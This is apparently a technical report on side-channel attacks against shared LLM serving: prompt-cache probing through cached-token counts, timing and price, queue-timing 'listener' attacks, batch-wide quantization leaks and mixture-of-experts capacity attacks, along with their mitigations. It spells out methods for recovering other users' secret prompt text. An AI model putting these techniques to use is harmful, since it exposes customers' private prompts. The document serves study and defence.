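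The researchers reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

### The providers' current rules

OpenAI does not share caches between organizations or across regional processing boundaries. On Anthropic's own API, each workspace has a separate cache, according to the company's *Prompt caching*. A workspace is a subdivision that an organization can create for a team or project. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, Anthropic separates caches only by organization. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google separates Gemini caches by project.

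The 2024 audit found global cache sharing at Fireworks. The company now keeps a separate cache for each account on its shared servers, citing timing attacks as a reason. On a rented dedicated deployment, all of a customer's requests share one cache unless the customer adds an isolation key. DeepSeek said in 2024 that it separated caches by user, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this from the reported token counts.

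Requests inside these boundaries normally share a cache. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that parallel sessions of its coding agent in the same directory read each other's cache. A boundary that protects one company from another may therefore be too wide for agents that should not learn about each other.

Cached text also lasts longer than it used to. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching in 2024, it always removed entries within an hour of their last use. It now keeps them for at least 30 minutes on GPT-5.6 and later models, and customers can pay for a minimum of 12 hours. Some older models can keep entries for up to 24 hours. Anthropic offers minimum lifetimes of five minutes and one hour. Each use of an entry restarts that period, so a probe that finds a text also keeps it available for the next probe. Google lets customers create a cache explicitly and set its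 expiry time.

More providers now cache prompts. The 2024 audit detected no caching at the French company Mistral, but Mistral's *Prompt caching* now explains how to use the feature and where to find the number of cached tokens.

### Why the token count is a clearer signal than timing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Fireworks, DeepSeek and Mistral all report how many of a prompt's tokens came from the cache. Customers need this number to check their costs, but it also makes the cache much easier to probe. An observer who relies on timing has to repeat a noisy measurement while avoiding text cached by earlier probes. With the reported token count, a single response can be enough.

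Cached-token counts reveal cache hits more clearly than timing does, especially for short prompts. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* compared cached and uncached requests over 2,300 prompts and found that the cached ones were only 7% faster at 1,024 tokens, but 67% faster at 150,000 tokens or more. Ordinary variation in response time can easily hide a 7% difference, but the count still changes from zero to 1,024.

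Response time is not always a reliable sign of a cache hit. When Fahey (2026) tested the provider Groq in *CacheProbe*, requests whose opening matched an earlier one took 766 ms on average, while fresh ones took 460 ms, although Groq's token counts confirmed that the cache was working. Sun, Cai and colleagues analysed 380 response times from their earlier experiments and could barely tell hits from misses. Those responses were not streamed, so they had only the total times and could not test how well the time to first token would distinguish the two.

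The price of a request also reveals whether it hit the cache. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to write text to the five-minute cache and $0.20 per million to read it back. A 10,000-token probe costs 5 cents on a miss and 0.2 cents on a hit. Even if a provider removed the cached-token count from its responses, anyone who could see the charge for a single request could still tell a hit from a miss.

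However, an attacker cannot always use the count to guess a message one word at a time, because a hit requires reproducing everything up to the point where a stored entry ends. On GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI stores openings that end at particular points, by default the end of the latest message. Anthropic stores an entry only at the end of a block that the customer or the system has marked. These rules do little to protect a message with only one unknown detail, and they do not stop someone who has a complete document from confirming that it was cached.

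### When an intermediary puts many customers in one account

Providers can separate caches only between accounts they can see. Many customers buy model access through a gateway or relay, a company that offers many providers' models through one interface. OpenRouter, one of the largest, reports more than 10 million users. It gives each customer a separate key but normally forwards requests to providers under its own credentials. A provider that shares a cache within each organization may therefore share one cache among OpenRouter's customers.

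Fahey tested for cache sharing between November 12 and December 8, 2025, and presented the results in May 2026. He tested one model from each of OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks over three routes: directly to the provider, through OpenRouter with OpenRouter's credentials, and through OpenRouter with each customer's own provider key. He tested each route with a single account and with a pair of accounts. For each of the 18 combinations of provider, route and account setup, he collected 250 pairs of requests, one fresh and one possibly cached, using random 4,096-token prompts whose first 3,891 tokens matched. He looked at both response times and reported token counts.

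Two accounts that went straight to a provider showed no sign of sharing. Through OpenRouter's own credentials, all three providers showed some:

- On Groq, every probe that came back with a cached-token count showed a hit on the other account's text, although the timing result was not significant.
- On Fireworks, the times differed with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.
- On OpenAI, 4.8% of the probes, or about 12 of 250, showed a hit.

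The OpenAI result falls well short of Fahey's standard for detection, which required hits on more than half of the requests. Even 12 hits are evidence of sharing, though, because two random prompts of this length would not match by accident. The low hit rate suggests that an attacker would usually miss a text that another customer had sent once. When the two customers used their own provider keys, the sharing disappeared on all three providers.

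Fahey did not try to recover an unknown prompt or test ordinary applications. He first contacted OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged his report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after he sent an invitation to view it.

### Finding where the separation is lost

Supplying a personal key changes the account, but it can also change which capacity serves the request and how OpenRouter routes it, so Fahey's comparison does not isolate the cause. Sun, Cai and colleagues tried to isolate it in August 2026. Their basic test uses four requests and relies only on token counts. The researchers control two customers of the same relay, called Alice and Bob.

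| Request | Cached tokens if they share a cache | Cached tokens if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a new random text | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends the same text | 1,408 | 0 |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Bob sends an unrelated text | 0 | 0 |

The second request is the probe. The third confirms that the provider stored the text, since a zero for Bob could also mean that caching had failed. The fourth checks that the service doesn't report a hit for every request.

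The researchers ran this test on five open-source relay programs: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. By default, none of them chose the provider credential based on which customer sent the request. When the researchers gave Alice and Bob the same credential, all five programs let Bob see cache hits on Alice's text, at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time. At one unnamed provider, Bob saw Alice's text in all five trials when they shared both an account and a label that the provider uses to group cached text. When either the account or the label differed, he saw it in none of five. In a relay that switched between two provider keys, Bob saw the text in all three trials where he and Alice drew the same key and in none of the three where they drew different keys. The samples are small, but the result changed with the condition every time,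 and Alice's own repeated request still hit the cache.

Separation between customers could also be lost when one relay forwarded requests to another, because the second could replace the customer's label with its own and put everyone back in one cache. Within Sub2API, the general OpenAI connection let Bob see Alice's text, while the connection built for Grok, xAI's family of models, kept them apart. Knowing which software a relay runs is therefore not enough to tell whether it separates its customers.

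Even a careful operator may be unable to give every customer a separate cache, because providers limit how many one relay can obtain. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization, so a relay with 1,000 customers would have to place about ten in each, and each customer could then probe nine others. At OpenAI, a relay cannot create additional organizations on its own. OpenAI accepts a cache key with each request, which Fahey and Sun, Cai and colleagues describe as guidance for routing rather than a security boundary. OpenAI's documentation from November 2026, however, recommends a separate key per customer to help prevent "cache-hit probing". This helps only if the relay sets the key itself and passes it on with every request, and in the tests one of LiteLLM's connections dropped it.

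### How common the problem is, and how much it reveals

To see how common this is, Sun, Cai and colleagues selected the 28 proprietary chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily rankings during one week in the summer of 2026. Bob could see Alice's text on at least one route for 12 of them. The result was negative for one model and inconclusive for 11, and the researchers did not test the other four. The 12 models carried 33.7% of the traffic to the 28. The share of traffic exposed could be different, because the researchers tested one pair of accounts and a model may have several routes. But 12 of the 13 conclusive results were positive, which suggests that the sharing is not peculiar to one model.

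They also found four relays that independent operators run on two of the five programs. Three of the relays showed sharing, though one did so in only 2 of 9 valid tests and another in only 1 of 8. Gemini's automatic cache showed no sharing between customers in any valid test.

In most of these cases, Bob learns only that someone behind the same provider account recently sent a text he already has. That could still confirm that a leaked system prompt is genuine and in use. The minimum length for caching offers little protection, because the text can include a long public opening. In all 17 published sets of instructions that the researchers examined for the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, more than 1,024 tokens came before any private text.

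On one commercial relay, the researchers also recovered text that the attacker did not know. Alice sent a Grok model about 960 known words followed by eight secret ones, each drawn from a list of four. Bob sent the known words plus one candidate and read the cached token count. For the first secret word, the three wrong candidates each gave 1,126 cached tokens and the right one gave 1,127. Bob kept the right word and repeated the process until he had found all eight, out of 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences.

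Bob's own probes also enter the cache and could have caused a one-token difference. To rule this out, the researchers compared each count with the count for a parallel text that only Bob had sent. They then repeated the procedure without Alice's message, and no candidate stood out. The attack took 128 requests, and the controls and Alice's own messages brought the total to 258.

This worked because the relay's route reported the number of cached tokens exactly. Of 11 Grok models on one relay, only one did this consistently, and two reported the number in blocks of 128. When the researchers tested eight candidates per word instead of four, the right word still stood out at all seven positions they reached across two runs. But in each run, one of the wrong candidates missed the cache altogether, and the procedure stopped without a guess. The researchers found no commercial service where they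 could reliably recover arbitrary text. They estimate that finding eight words from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests with the same controls, though an attacker who tolerated more mistakes could use fewer.

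## Reading other requests through the queue

Abu Bakar found that on a busy server, a probe's own response time doesn't reliably show whether the guessed text was cached. In *Where the Savings Go* (November 2026), Sun and Xiao therefore ignored the probe's response and watched "listeners", which are requests without the guessed text that wait in the same queue. PromptPeek had also surrounded its guesses with other requests, but it needed a scheduler that sorted the queue by cached text. Listeners work when the engine takes requests in order of arrival, which is the usual default.

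### One saving, copied to every request behind it

A cache hit removes tokens from the queue. Because the engine processes requests in order and never idles while work is waiting, every request behind the hit moves forward by that many tokens.

Suppose the budget is four tokens and a step takes 10 ms. A probe has four guessed tokens and two new ones, and five listeners of two tokens each are queued behind it.

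| Step | Guessed text not cached | Guessed text cached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first four tokens of the probe | last two tokens of the probe, listener 1 |
| 2 | last two tokens of the probe, listener 1 | listeners 2 and 3 |
| 3 | listeners 2 and 3 | listeners 4 and 5 |
| 4 | listeners 4 and 5 | free for other work |

The cache hit saves the GPU one step, or 10 ms, so each of the five listeners gets its first token 10 ms sooner. Each would gain the full 10 ms however many were waiting. This lead lasts until the engine runs out of work.

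Sun and Xiao measured this on an otherwise idle vLLM server running Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia L40S GPU. When a probe hit 1,024 cached tokens, all 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 ms earlier. On SGLang, the shift ranged from 9 ms for a 256-token hit to 389 ms for 4,096 tokens. On vLLM, when a probe arrived while 16 answers were already in progress, their next six tokens came 8 to 279 ms sooner if it hit, depending on the length of the cached text.

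Steps can also magnify a small saving, because a request gets its first token only when a step ends. If the queued requests fill their steps exactly, one extra token at the front pushes the end of the next request into a later step, which does the same to the request behind it, and so on down the queue. In one experiment, a cache hit on one 16-token block made seven of the eight listeners finish 156 to 162 ms earlier, about one full step. The eighth gained only about 30 ms, because the step it avoided would have held just the 16 leftover tokens.

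The probe's own time to first token barely changed in that experiment. An observer who used that time had an advantage of 0.07, compared with 0.987 for one who used the listeners. Delaying the probe's answer so that a hit looks like a miss would therefore leave the more informative signal, from the listeners, in place.

Security researchers have long known that a shared queue reveals what other people are doing. Sun and Xiao cite earlier work in which a program timed its own short tasks in the Chrome browser's event loop to see when other code was running. They also cite work on network packets queued behind a victim's. In those cases the observer detects either the victim's activity as it happens or the work that activity causes. The listeners instead detect text that the victim left in the cache, possibly after the victim has gone offline.

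### Counting steps on a busy server

An observer can tell whether the probe hit from the listeners' delays alone if the server is idle. On a busy server, each delay also depends on how many other users' requests are ahead, so Sun and Xiao counted steps instead of milliseconds. Prompts that finish in the same step get their first tokens together, so an observer with several requests in the queue can work out which of them shared a step.

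In the example above, suppose another listener, ahead of the probe, finished in the step just before the table begins. The next listener's answer comes one step after that listener's if the guessed text was cached and two steps after if it wasn't. A long queue ahead of them all would delay both answers equally, so the number of steps between them wouldn't change. If a cache hit saves less than a full step, the observer can look at how the listeners divide between steps, since an uncached probe takes up room that listeners would otherwise have used.

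The method has to meet the same conditions as any probe, and a few more. The listeners must run on the same instance as the probe. No priority rule may let later requests overtake earlier ones, and the engine must have enough memory and batch slots for the whole group. The count is also safest if nobody else's request arrives in the middle of the observer's own. If other requests arrive at random, at an average of λ per second, and the observer's requests take w seconds to enter the queue, then

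probability that no other request arrives = e^(−λw)

With 2.27 other requests per second, a 98 ms window stays clear about 80% of the time. On the L40S the window could not be shorter than about 22 ms, so with more than about ten other requests per second it would stay clear less often than that. However, the count can still be correct after an interruption. In an analysis of interrupted trials, the reading was wrong in 24 of 44 cases where the interrupting request's length could confuse the count, but in only 3 of the 180 other cases.

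To test the method under realistic traffic, Sun and Xiao replayed the request lengths and arrival times from a 2023 trace of conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They scaled the traffic to fractions of the rate at which the engine saturates. At half capacity, two to three requests arrived per second and around 40 to 50 were running at once. In each trial, the victim sent either the text in question or a different one of the same length, and the observer had one attempt to tell which.

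They ran the experiment three times. In the first run, a design flaw sometimes merged the answers from two steps, and the advantage for 256-token texts fell as low as 0.50. They fixed the flaw before the second run and kept every setting unchanged for the third, which guards against tuning the method to one set of data. In the second and third runs, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, both on an idle server and at up to half of capacity.

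Under the same traffic, the probe's own response time was nearly useless for a 1,024-token text, with an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. This agrees with the collapse that Abu Bakar measured, but that collapse gives little reassurance because the saving hidden in one response time is still visible in how several response times are grouped.

The method also produced very few false alarms. In an analysis made after the runs, an observer who answered "cached" only on a clear reading was wrong in 1 of 782 trials with uncached text. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.61%. Even at that rate, if one candidate text in 100 is cached, a "cached" verdict is right at least 62% of the time, compared with about 4% for the earlier observer with an advantage of 0.70. If only one candidate in 1,000 is cached, the minimum falls from 62% to 14%, so testing a long list of unlikely guesses would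 still produce many false alarms.

The result held for a second trace, mostly of short API calls. It nearly held for a mixture-of-experts model, in which the computation depends partly on the text, with an advantage of 0.95 to 1.00. An encrypted web proxy between the observer and the server lowered the advantage to between 0.88 and 0.98 and raised the false alarm rate to nearly 3%. The proxy scattered the arrival times by only about a millisecond, and Sun and Xiao did not find out why it had this effect.

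One experiment shows how knowing that a text is cached can expose a private question. The victim asked questions of a retrieval-augmented (RAG) system that drew on 48 Wikipedia articles, and the observer tried to tell which of four candidate passages the system had retrieved first. The observer was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. The passage reveals roughly what the question was about without the observer seeing it. Knowing when the victim asked helped the observer considerably. Sun and Xiao do not claim that an observer can reconstruct an unknown prompt on a busy server.

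### Several instances, larger budgets and fuller memory

All these results come from one engine on one GPU, but a commercial service may run many. Sun and Xiao repeated the experiment with two and four instances, with other GPUs and with a larger model.

| Set-up | Length of text, tokens | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances, cache-aware routing | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
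| Two instances, cache-aware routing | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Four instances, cache-aware routing | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four instances, cache-aware routing | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Two instances, requests sent to each in turn | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four instances, requests sent to each in turn | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, one instance on each, cache-aware routing | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
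| One H100 GPU | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Cache-aware routing helps the observer because it sends the probe to the instance that already holds the victim's text. If the gateway ignores the cache and sends requests to each instance in turn, a single probe often reaches an instance without that text. With two instances, this roughly halved the observer's advantage. With four, the probe reached the victim's instance in only 13% of trials. But ignoring the cache is an inefficient way to stop the leak, because legitimate requests miss the cached text just as often as the probe does. Sending one probe to every instance also brought the advantage back to between 0.34 and 0.84.

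A larger token budget makes short texts harder to detect because the skipped work fills a smaller part of each step, so the observer needs more listeners to see the difference. With the L40S's budget of 2,048 tokens, one reading took 20 requests for a 4,096-token text and 176 for a 256-token text. On GPUs with more memory, such as the RTX PRO 6000 and the H100, vLLM's default budget is 8,192 tokens. On two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was only 0.14 to 0.45.

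Heavy load caused a different kind of failure. At three quarters of capacity on a single L40S, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the server had sometimes evicted the victim's text before the probe arrived. This happened in about 30% of the relevant trials when the cache was fullest. The observer's own requests contributed to the evictions, especially with the 70-billion-parameter model, where one reading took 60,000 to 80,000 tokens and pushed out the text it was meant to detect. At 90% of capacity and above, the observer's requests and the regular traffic together overloaded the engine.

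OpenAI and Anthropic now guarantee to keep cached text for a minimum time, which removes this obstacle on their services. But Sun and Xiao did not run the attack on any deployed service, and outsiders do not know a commercial provider's budget, routing or number of instances.

### Load visibility on three commercial services

Listeners on an ordinary shared engine can usually detect other people's work, which they must be able to do to detect a cache hit. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) points out that engines such as vLLM and SGLang set no explicit limit on how far other clients' demand may delay a token. Listeners can also learn from the gaps between output tokens. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that these gaps grow on vLLM as the shared KV memory fills up, though a provider can hide them by buffering the output.

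In *Isonomy*, also from November 2026, Sun and Xiao asked whether customers of large commercial services can detect each other's work. This mattered because their proposed system hides a cache hit only in the timing of the request that hits. They define load visibility as the advantage with which a set of listeners can tell whether a given request is present.

Load visibility limits what listeners can learn about the cache. A probe that hits and a probe that misses can each be compared with no probe at all. If the listeners can barely tell either one from an empty place in the queue, they cannot tell the two from each other much better:

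advantage for hit versus miss ≤ load visibility of the hit + load visibility of the miss

If each term on the right is at most 0.02, the listeners' advantage is at most 0.04. This bound holds for any scheduler, so a customer can test a service even if its engine is secret. The test also works on a service that does not share its cache between customers, because measuring load visibility requires no cache hits.

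Sun and Xiao tested the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs, using one of each company's smaller models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). In each trial, a sender randomly submitted either a very long prompt or a 64-token one. Four short listener requests went out just before it and 16 just after. Every prompt was fresh random text, so nothing came from the cache. If a listener request had to wait behind the long prompt, its first token should have come noticeably later.

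The sender's own waiting time served as a control, because the test would be meaningless if even the sender could not detect the extra work. The last two columns of the table give 95% upper bounds on the listeners' advantage. "One listener" uses the response time of a single later listener. "Whole burst" compares the average time of the 16 later listeners with that of the four earlier ones.

| Service | Long prompt, tokens | Trials | Sender's extra wait | One listener | Whole burst |
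|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 131,072 | 3,000 | 1,405 ms | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| OpenAI | 98,304 | 400 | 381 ms | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Gemini | 98,304 | 384 | 759 ms | 0.035 | 0.148 |

Using the sender's own wait to identify the long prompt gave an advantage of 0.79 on OpenAI and at least 0.99 on the other two services. The listeners detected nothing beyond measurement noise, and their estimated advantage for the whole burst was between −0.02 and 0.01 on all three. The upper bounds are higher for OpenAI and Gemini mainly because those tests had far fewer trials, so the table is not a ranking of how well the companies separate their customers.

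Sun and Xiao double these figures to get a limit on detecting cache hits, since a hit and a miss each contribute one term. They assume that the long prompt takes the same route as a probe would and is at least as visible. Doubling raises the highest single-listener bound from 0.037 to 0.074, and the whole-burst bounds to about 0.10 for Anthropic, 0.22 for OpenAI and 0.30 for Gemini. These limits are far below the laboratory advantage of 0.98, but those for OpenAI and Gemini do not rule out a modest leak.

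### Why the laboratory result may not carry over

The most obvious difference is that a commercial provider decides where each request runs, whereas in the laboratory the listeners shared an instance with the probe or could find out which one it was on. If a provider spread requests at random over 100 instances, only about one listener in 100 would queue behind the long prompt. Sun and Xiao's measurements are consistent with this. Assuming that extra work never speeds a listener up, their data imply that at most 0.6% of listeners on Anthropic, 5.1% on Gemini and 9.8% on OpenAI were delayed by as much as the sender was.

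Placement may not be the only reason the listeners detected nothing. In a further test, the sender and the listeners all began with the same cached text, which should encourage a cache-aware gateway to put them on the same machine. According to OpenAI's documentation, such requests run on a machine that holds the text. The listeners still detected nothing on any of the three services. However, with about 196 trials per service, this test was much less sensitive, and on OpenAI it could not rule out an advantage of about 0.13 for one listener. Popular text may also be stored on several machines, so the sender and the listeners may still have been separated.

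Timing was also less precise on Anthropic's API. In the laboratory, answers from the same step typically reached the observer within a fraction of a millisecond of each other. On the API, the answers to a single burst were scattered by 100 to 190 ms and came back in nearly random order, so an observer could hardly count steps. But scatter of that size would not hide a delay of 1.4 seconds, so it cannot explain why the listeners did not detect the long prompt at all. Either few of them were waiting behind it, or the provider's scheduler did not make them wait. A scheduler that lets short prompts overtake long ones would have that effect and would also break the attack's condition that requests run in order of arrival. The test does not show which explanation is correct.

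The test also leaves several possibilities untested. It used only a few summaries of the listeners' first-token times, and a different summary might reveal more. It did not measure the gaps between tokens in longer answers, where Wang and colleagues found their signal. It covered one model per company, and a less popular model might run on fewer instances, making it easier to share one with a victim. An observer might also do better by waiting for certain conditions on the service, such as an unusually quiet period.

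The evidence is weaker for shorter prompts. When Sun and Xiao repeated the OpenAI test with 16,384-token prompts and 1,800 trials, the sender's own wait grew by only 40 ms, and using that wait to identify the longer prompt gave an advantage of just 0.12. Because the extra work was barely detectable even to the sender, the listeners' failure to detect it is little evidence of how well OpenAI separates its customers.

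The results also do not extend to smaller deployments. A company that runs one vLLM instance for its staff or its agents has the setup that Sun and Xiao attacked successfully, with one queue, default scheduling and a cache that everyone shares unless the operator separates it. Such a company can run the load-visibility test on its own server, because the test needs only ordinary requests.

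## How requests in one batch change each other's numerical results

The attackers in Sun and Xiao's attack measured only token arrival times. Requests in the same batch can also change the numerical results used to generate each other's answers, and occasionally the words in those answers.

In principle, a request's result depends only on its own text, because the attention mask keeps its tokens from attending to those of other requests. For speed, engineers sometimes round the whole batch on a common scale or limit how many tokens one part of the model accepts, and the text of other requests can then affect the result. Even when requests stay mathematically separate, an engine may add the same numbers in a different order as the batch grows, which changes the rounding. This reveals much less about other requests, because it depends on how much work is in the batch and hardly at all on the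 text.

### One rounding scale for the whole batch

Language models usually compute with 16-bit numbers. Quantization replaces these with 8-bit numbers, which need half the memory and allow faster computation. The model's weights never change, so an operator can quantize them once, before deployment. The activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes for each token, differ from request to request. With dynamic quantization, the engine looks at the activations as they come up and chooses a scale that fits them. An 8-bit integer has 256 levels, so 255 steps have to span the range from the smallest value to the largest:

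scale = (max − min) / 255

The engine stores each value as the nearest whole number of steps. (It also adds an offset, left out here, that shifts the results into the range 0 to 255.)

Suppose one request's activations run from −1 to 1. The scale, which is the size of one step, is 2/255, or about 0.00784. The value 0.30 is 38.25 steps from zero, so the engine rounds it to 38 steps, or about 0.298. Then a request whose activations run from −2 to 10 joins the batch. If the engine computes one scale for both requests, the scale becomes 12/255, or about 0.0471. Now 0.30 is 6.375 steps, which the engine rounds to 6, or about 0.282. At this scale, 0.28 and 0.30 become the same number, and 0.02 becomes zero.

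The model now gives slightly different probabilities to the next token of the first sender's answer, even though that sender's request is the same. The size of the change depends on the most extreme activations in the neighbour's request, which depend on its text. This happens in every layer, each with its own extreme activations, so two different tokens in the neighbour's request rarely change the probabilities in exactly the same way.

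An attack published in April 2026 turns these traces back into text. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, call the effect Quantamination. Their attacker needs an API that returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose. OpenRouter is one service that offers them. If the model's weights are public, the attack has two stages:

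1. The attacker sends an ordinary request that decodes alongside the victim's. Each step processes one token from each of them, and the attacker records the log-probability of the token that comes back.
2. On their own computer, the attacker repeats the step with a guess in the victim's place, starting with the likeliest tokens. When the log-probability matches the recorded one to within 0.000001, the attacker keeps the guess and moves on to the next step.

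Because the attacker tests guesses offline, they need to share a batch with the victim only once, and the provider never sees the wrong guesses. In a cache attack, by contrast, the attacker has to send every guess to the server. If the model's weights are secret, the attacker must instead test guesses through the API, in batches that contain nobody else's requests.

The researchers tried 100 secrets of up to 20 tokens for each row of the table below. They ran everything on ordinary processors and gave up on any secret that took more than four hours.

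| Model | Source of the secrets | Secrets finished, out of 100 | Tokens recovered correctly | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | news | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
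| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

The recovery rate of 99.6% to 100% covers only the runs that finished in time. TinyStories was trained only on children's stories, so it ranked the correct token low on other kinds of text, and most of those runs timed out. Guessing in random order would take about 25,000 attempts per token. The first token is the hardest, at 5,000 to 7,000 guesses, because no earlier text narrows the choice.

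These models are very small, and every batch held exactly two requests. In a larger batch, the attacker could fill all the places but one with copies of the same request. But on a busy service, other users' requests would take some of those places, and each would add another unknown token to guess at the same time. The experiment also started every secret with an empty context. On a real server, the victim's prompt comes first and affects every activation in the answer, so an attacker who did not know the prompt could not repeat the victim's half of the calculation.

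Commercial services are also noisy. Foerster and colleagues sent "Hello my name is" to a Llama model through OpenRouter 20 times, at a setting that should give the same result every time, and the log-probabilities still varied. An attack that relies on matches to one part in a million would need a less noisy service or a way to average out the noise.

A test on image classifiers shows that this kind of attack can identify another input in the batch if the attacker has an exact copy to compare, but reveals almost nothing if the attacker has only similar inputs. The researchers tried to identify a handwritten digit that shared a batch with the attacker's own image. When the exact image was among 10,000 candidates, they found it in all 20 trials on each of the two deeper networks. When they removed that image from the list and tried only to tell which digit it showed, they were right 10% to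 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Foerster and colleagues also surveyed which software computes one scale over the whole batch. FP8, in the table, is an 8-bit floating-point format.

| Software | Configuration | Does it use one scale for the batch? |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | FP8 quantization at launch | yes, by default |
| SGLang | FP8 through the torchao library, "per tensor" | yes, if the operator selects it |
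| ONNX Runtime | dynamic quantization | yes, by default |
| PyTorch | its general quantization tools | yes, by default |

SGLang's other 8-bit modes compute a separate scale for each token, as do DeepSpeed's 8-bit mode and vLLM when the operator prepares the model beforehand with a tool called llm-compressor. Per-token scales remove the leak completely. In the example above, the engine would round the neighbour's token in steps of 0.0471 and the first request's in steps of 0.00784, so 0.30 would stay at 0.298 whoever else was in the batch. Switching to per-token scales also improves accuracy, because an extreme value in one token no longer makes the rounding coarser for the others. It can also speed up the calculation, because the GPU's cores no longer have to exchange results to find a common maximum. Static scales, which an engineer sets in advance from sample data, also remove the leak.

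### Experts that run out of room

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token, so a token passes through only 12.9 billion of the model's 46.7 billion parameters. If every expert processes all the tokens the router sends it, a token's result does not depend on the rest of the batch.

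Some implementations cap the number of tokens per expert to avoid wasting memory and computation. With n experts, k experts per token and T tokens in the batch, the average load of an expert is kT/n tokens, and the cap is

capacity = C × kT/n

where C is a margin that the engineers choose. Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it, and the tokens that filled it may belong to somebody else.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (February 2024) that an attacker could fill an expert on purpose. Mixtral has no cap on the number of tokens per expert, so they added one. Their batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens each, for an average load of 24 tokens per expert, and with C = 1.6 the cap was 38. The victim's prompt, "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", came last in the batch, and the attacker wrote the other seven. The attacker changed a few words at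 a time and kept the changes that made the right answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, the victim's token skipped it, and the model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

Even before the attack, the model's prediction was uncertain, with a probability of 26% for "2" and about 20% for "1". The attack also failed when each expert could hold at least half of the batch. When it worked, it could corrupt another user's answer, but it did not reveal anything about the victim's prompt.

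Eight months later, the same three researchers and Nicholas Carlini used full experts to read another user's message (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*). They changed the router to use expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch. The attack relies on tied scores. The attacker knows the beginning of the victim's message and submits it followed by a guess at the next token. If the guess is right, the model computes the same values for the guessed token and the victim's token, so the expert gives them the same score.

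The attacker fills the expert with other tokens until only one place remains. When two tokens tie for that place, the software gives it to whichever comes first in the batch. The attacker therefore runs the batch twice, placing their request before the victim's in one run and after it in the other. If the attacker has guessed the victim's token correctly, the two tokens tie, so the expert processes the attacker's token in one run and drops it in the other, which changes the attacker's output. The output stays the same if the guess is wrong, because the scores differ and the order has no effect.

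The attack recovered 4,833 of 4,838 tokens from the 1,000 most common English words, at about 100 queries per token. The set-up heavily favoured the attacker. Each token was a single letter, so there were only 27 candidates. The researchers also rounded some of the model's numbers so that equal tokens would tie exactly. They assumed that the attacker had the model's weights, controlled the order of the batch and could repeatedly get the victim's message into it.

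They also used only the first two layers of Mixtral. To interpret an output, the attacker had to consider every combination of experts that might have processed a token. Two layers of eight experts give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and each further layer multiplies that number by 256. The researchers judged the attack infeasible against real systems at the time.

Neither attack works on the routing in several of the best-known open models. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Opportunistic Expert Activation* that Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all give each token the experts that score highest for that token. Without a cap on how many tokens each expert accepts, other requests in the batch cannot change which experts process a token. The developers of vLLM have checked that DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b can give the same output in any batch, which would be hard to achieve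 if the engine dropped tokens from full experts. Expert-choice routing across different customers' requests and per-token routing with a tight cap remain exposed. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a closed model uses either.

A newer optimization could make a request's results depend on the rest of its batch again. During decode, the speed of a mixture-of-experts layer depends mainly on how many different experts the GPU must load from memory. With 128 experts, eight per token and a batch of 16 requests, a step needs about 82 different experts on average. Oncescu and colleagues guarantee each token only its few highest-scoring experts and fill its remaining places with experts that the GPU is already loading for other requests. At a batch size of 16, this cut the time spent in these layers by 39% on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and by 15% on one with 235 billion, with no significant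 loss of accuracy.

But a token's experts, and therefore its output, now depend on which other tokens are in the batch. *XShare* (2026) and *BASE* (2026) also choose experts based on the whole batch, and *BASE* sets a fixed limit on how many the GPU loads. These are research proposals, and the 2024 attacks do not apply directly to them. But Yona and colleagues expected other routing methods that link the requests in a batch to be open to similar attacks.

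### The order of addition

Many customers have already noticed a milder form of dependence. Commercial services often return different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where the answers should be identical because the model always picks the most probable token.

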